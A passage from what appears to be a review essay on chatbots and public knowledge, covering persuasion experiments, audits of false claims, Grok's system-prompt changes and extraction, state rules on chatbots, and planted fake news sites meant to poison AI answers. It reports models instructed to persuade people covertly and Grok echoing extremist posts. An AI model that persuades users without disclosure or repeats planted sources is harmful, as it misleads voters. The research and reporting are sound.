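Two American studies found that chatbots can help people learn about political issues. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, had people look into crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users, and they understood what they had read somewhat better. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot that drew on California's official guide to the November 2024 referendums. Its users answered detailed questions better and were less overconfident than voters who used a conventional digital guide. These trials support the case for a shared assistant, at least when it has good sources. They are less reassuring about rare errors, because average knowledge can rise even if everyone learns the same false detail.

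Using an assistant might also leave people less able to judge information without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week study of 67 people. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with images were real, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. They were 21% more accurate with the chatbot's help, according to the MIT Media Lab's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*. But MIT News reports that their ability to spot fake news without help fell by 15%.

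This result fits Hila's argument that a reliable assistant gives people less reason to understand things for themselves. But the study is small, and scores can also fall over a month because people get bored or the items get harder. The researchers suggest that chatbots that ask questions are better for learning than those that give the answer, though someone who wants a quick fact may not want to be questioned first.

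### Effects on other people

People usually discuss what they have read, so an assistant can influence some people who never use it. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Each participant rated a political statement on a five-point scale from true to false. The control group then saw three other participants' answers. The rest saw two other participants' answers and one from a bot, which tailored its argument to the reader's likely news preferences and style of reasoning. Everyone could then revise their rating and choose whom to follow in the next round.

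Participants who saw the bot's answer moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 in the control group. About 70% of them chose to follow the bot at least once. They also followed people with more accurate views, a result that held when Proma and colleagues excluded the bot from the calculation. A correct answer therefore spread beyond the person who received it.

However, the researchers had told the bot which statements were true, whereas an ordinary assistant has to work that out for itself. The experiment shows that people will listen to an accurate bot, but a confident bot with the wrong answer might spread it in the same way. Proma and colleagues also warn that someone could build a malicious version.

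### Assistants with instructions to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on deliberate persuasion. Nearly 77,000 UK adults took part, and 19 language models tried to change participants' views on 707 political issues in conversations of two to ten turns. A conversation shifted opinions 2.9 to 3.6 percentage points further than a written message from the same model, making it roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

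Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

That seems to conflict with the trials by Luettgau and colleagues, in which persuasive prompts did not reduce what people learned, but the two studies measured different things. A chatbot can change someone's opinion of a policy by choosing which true facts to mention, and a test of factual knowledge would not detect it. This makes capture harder to notice, since an owner could influence opinion without having the assistant say anything false.

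Later work also tested whether models could influence people's actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers instructed models to get people to sign real UK petitions without revealing this aim. The control group chatted about neutral topics such as recycling.

A simple warning may give users some protection against AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. GPT-4.1 argued with participants about housing policy, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of fifteen other political questions. Before the conversation, some participants read a short notice that someone can prompt a language model to persuade and that its information may be selective. The notice reduced the change in their opinions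 by about 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). It did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference.

The warning's true protection could be larger than 48%. The models usually argued against the participant's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time anyway. Some of the change in the control group was probably not persuasion, so a warning could not have prevented it. The protection could also be smaller in everyday use, because participants had only just read the warning and answered straight after the conversation. People who see the same warning every day may stop reading it, and an owner who wanted to manipulate users would have no reason to display it. Orchinik and Rand also leave open whether such warnings would make people resist an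 assistant that was correcting a false belief.

### Simulated users

No experiment has measured how years of ordinary use affect a whole population's opinions, so some researchers have simulated it. The best-known attempt is Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 *Financial Times* column, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used answers from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, and found that all the leading chatbots he tested nudge people away from extreme positions.

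In a critical article for UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch describes the method. The "people" were language models, half of them instructed to hold particular views based on the survey. Each discussed political subjects with a chatbot. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each "person's" new opinion as 80% of the original plus 20% of the chatbot's.

This is the formula that Thejaswi and colleagues used for writing style, with λ set to 0.2. If a chatbot always gives an answer of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, someone at 0 moves to 1 and someone at 10 moves to 9. Any chatbot with moderate answers would therefore reduce polarisation in this simulation. Burn-Murdoch tested only whether the chatbots' answers are moderate, which is useful to know, but assumed how far real people would follow them.

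Rosen-Birch says that Burn-Murdoch based the 20% on the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the models were trying to persuade. An assistant that is only answering questions may well have less influence. Rosen-Birch also objects that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which would weaken the pull towards the centre.

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions in which language models again played the people. Neutral assistants had more influence in groups of like-minded people than in mixed groups. Personalisation increased an assistant's influence when it took a side, whether for or against the user. They present these results as hypotheses to test on real people. Such tests would need to last for months and let participants choose their own questions, since many people never discuss politics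 with an assistant.

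## Deployed systems: accuracy, outside control and outages

Most evidence about the assistants people use comes from audits, in which journalists or researchers ask a chatbot prepared questions and grade the answers. Audits can show that a failure happens but not how often ordinary users encounter it, because auditors tend to pick questions likely to expose faults. They also don't measure what anyone came to believe.

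### False claims and weak sources

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether leading AI tools repeat false claims about topics in the news. In August 2025, 10 tools did so more than a third of the time. In January 2026, 11 tools did so more than 28% of the time. Neither figure shows whether people would have seen fewer false claims using a search engine.

A chatbot can reject a well-known falsehood and still rely on a poor source. NewsGuard also asked seven chatbots about the 2026 US midterm elections and published the results in Politico magazine in September. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*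 (2026) quotes the Politico article's claim that voters are getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries".

An answer that cites a partisan site may still be accurate, since a candidate's supporters can describe her tax plan correctly. But readers can't account for a source's stake in the answer if they don't know about it. NewsGuard also has a stake, because it sells reliability labels for news sources.

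Public broadcasters published their main audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) was still citing it in July 2026. Journalists from 22 broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue and 31% had problems with sourcing. The 45% covers more than factual errors, since an accurate answer with a missing or misleading citation could count towards it. The models tested are more than a year old, and the broadcasters whose journalists did the grading compete with assistants for the same audience.

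Questions about local elections seem especially hard. *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* cites an article by Tim Chambers on a test in which several AI systems answered 75 questions about the 2026 Scottish election. On average, 44.4% of the answers were at least partly wrong. Many of the facts a voter needs, such as who is standing in a constituency, are recent and appear on few websites.

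### Whether assistants fail together

ChatGPT was wrong on 46.2% of the Scottish questions and Grok on 9%. If both got the same questions and the same marking, Grok was right on at least four-fifths of the questions ChatGPT got wrong, so a voter who compared their answers would often have found a disagreement. This is more encouraging than the laboratory results on correlated errors, though it comes from one small test.

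NewsGuard's audits also show large differences between products. In August 2025, according to The Decoder, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, ChatGPT in 40% and a chatbot from the company Inflection in 57%. NewsGuard gave each chatbot only 30 prompts, so small gaps mean little, but Claude and the Inflection chatbot differed by 14 answers.

Models also differ in the sources they use. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for, read and cited when asked about the 2026 US Senate races. Grok favoured the *New York Times*, while Claude relied on Wikipedia. Models that search the web may therefore give more varied answers than models working from memory, provided the pages they find are independent of one another.

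Comparing answers from two assistants does not always expose a false claim. NewsGuard asked chatbots how many Taiwanese people had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot made the same false claim but cited AmigoNews.net, one of a network of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. A careful user who checked both citations could have concluded that the claim was well supported, since the assistants came from different countries and cited different sources.

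### Control by an owner

Developers give an assistant a system prompt, a set of instructions that it receives before each conversation. A developer can change the answers every user gets by editing a few lines of this prompt. This happened repeatedly in 2025 with Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X.

In February, users got Grok to display its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

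In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

In July, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and blamed a code change, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

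For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), *New York Times* reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its published prompts. They found that by 11 July the answers to more than half had moved to the right. In one case, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk objected and promised a fix, and the next day Grok named low fertility rates.

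These episodes show that an owner can change an assistant's political answers quickly, but they are weak evidence of how often owners do so. The public noticed the May and July failures because they were crude and because Grok replies on X, where anyone can read its answers. A subtler change in private chats would be much harder to notice. Publishing prompts helps outsiders detect changes, and the newspaper's test depended on it, but a company can also shape answers through training, which the prompt doesn't reveal. No one measured whether Grok's users changed their minds.

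### Control by governments

China regulates what chatbots may tell the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before launch.

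A 2024 technical standard explains how providers should test compliance. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a second set that includes questions about China's political system and history. A provider therefore can't comply just by making its chatbot avoid politics. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

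In August 2026, NewsGuard reported that seven leading Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time. The rules may not be the only cause, because models also pick up bias from their training text and the pages they retrieve. In another NewsGuard audit, top chatbots spread pro-China false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap to Chinese state-sponsored content, which dominates Mandarin media. A government that controls much of what people publish in a language can thus influence foreign assistants that it has no legal power over.

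Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

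The order doesn't regulate what assistants tell the public, so it is much weaker than the Chinese rules. It could still affect public answers if a supplier decided that one model was cheaper to maintain than two. Its main weakness as a protection against capture is that the government decides what counts as neutral, and the order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma.

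### Planted pages

Outsiders can try to influence an assistant by publishing web pages for it to find, without access to the company that runs it. The assistant may retrieve a page while answering a question, in which case the user may see a citation and the developer can block the site. The page may also enter the training data of a later model, where its influence is harder to trace.

*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), a report for the US public radio network NPR, found that ChatGPT was citing a network of fake local news sites before the midterms, while Google's products did not promote them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability,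 ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, whose 16 stories were all about him.

NPR could not find out who ran the sites. The sites probably had little effect on the election, since few Americans were using chatbots to learn about it. Google's results suggest that a company can keep such sites out of its answers.

Governments have paid for similar work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website for a supposed American think tank that published a hundred unsigned reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, traced the site to an advertising firm that the Israeli government had paid nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. These facts don't show how much chatbots' answers changed.

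Researchers disagree about how well the method works. The best-known dispute is over Pravda, a Moscow-based network. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard found in March 2025 that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found a much lower figure. About 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to warn that a claim was disputed. They concluded that chatbots refer to these sites mainly when reliable sources have published little on a subject, a gap known as a data void.

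Timing may explain part of the disagreement. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that its audits test claims during the month they are spreading, and that results also vary with a user's location, language and subscription. A new falsehood may have no rebuttal online for its first few days, so a test of older claims would find fewer failures.

The two explanations are also compatible. A propagandist doesn't need to outweigh the whole web on a question that few other pages address, such as one about a congressional race in Kalamazoo. Planted pages probably have little effect on well-covered subjects and much more on obscure or very recent ones, which would make assistants least reliable where users have the fewest other places to check.

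### What EU law now covers

EU law now treats ChatGPT as a major source of public information. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which sets rules for online services. It is the first AI chatbot the act covers, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million.

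ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act requires OpenAI, from January 2027, to assess and reduce the risks the service poses to elections, public health and media pluralism, pay for independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). That access could help with the main weakness of existing audits if it lets researchers study the questions people really ask.

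It's less clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as applying only to the part that retrieves web pages, not to the conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two, and argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Many answers involve no web search, so Stan's reading would leave out much of what people learn from ChatGPT.

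"Gatekeeper" has a narrower meaning in EU law than in general discussion of AI assistants. It is a status under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and no assistant had it as of September 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT "no longer looks far-fetched".

### Homogenisation in finished work

Laboratory tests found that models give similar answers to open-ended requests, but people may edit, combine or ignore those answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) instead analyses finished work, using 61,565 public programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026.

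Burtch began with an arbitrary choice in programming. Programs that use random numbers often set a "seed", a starting number that makes the results repeatable, and almost any number will do. Many programmers choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, about 42% of the programs that set a seed used this number. By May 2026, 91.9% did. Burtch's regression implies that the share grew by 0.3 percentage points a month before the launch and by about 1.2 points a month afterwards.

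Burtch then measured the similarity between programs in the same contest in two ways. One compared the text of the code, such as variable names. The other used a model that represents what code is meant to do, so that programs with the same method score as similar even if their wording differs. After ChatGPT's launch, programs became more alike in wording, but Burtch found no significant change in how similar their approaches were. Most of the convergence was in routine tasks such as loading data and drawing charts, and the choice of machine-learning algorithm was not affected.

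The confidence interval for the average difference in approach between programs is wide enough to include a decline as large as the one in wording. But the interval for the number of distinct directions in which a contest's programs vary in approach rules out a decline anywhere near that size. Approaches were slightly more alike in contests where more of the code appeared to be AI-written, though this association was about half as strong as the one for wording.

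Burtch's explanation is that people keep control of the choices they care about and leave the rest to the assistant. A Kaggle contestant, for example, specifies the algorithm but not the random seed. Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their rivals have missed. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a pension reform has no such incentive and may let the assistant choose both the facts and the framing, so the result may not carry over to public knowledge. Burtch himself expects approaches to converge more when users think the model knows better than they do.

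### Outages

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the web, made ChatGPT, Claude and X unavailable to many users for several hours. A routine database change had doubled the size of a configuration file, and Cloudflare's software could not load it. Having accounts with both ChatGPT and Claude did not protect users from the outage, because both services relied on Cloudflare.

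Outages also let researchers measure how much people depend on an assistant, because users do not choose when they lose access. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) found that share trading volumes fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell further for companies that had just released news. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news and waited, or traded less, without it.

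Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time, so the developers may have recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT rather than by managing without it.

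Both studies measured work, and neither tested whether people knew less or believed more falsehoods while ChatGPT was unavailable. Far fewer people used assistants at the time. An outage of a few hours can't show what a longer loss would do, because most people can put off a question until the next day. So far, no long outage has happened after other sources of information have closed.
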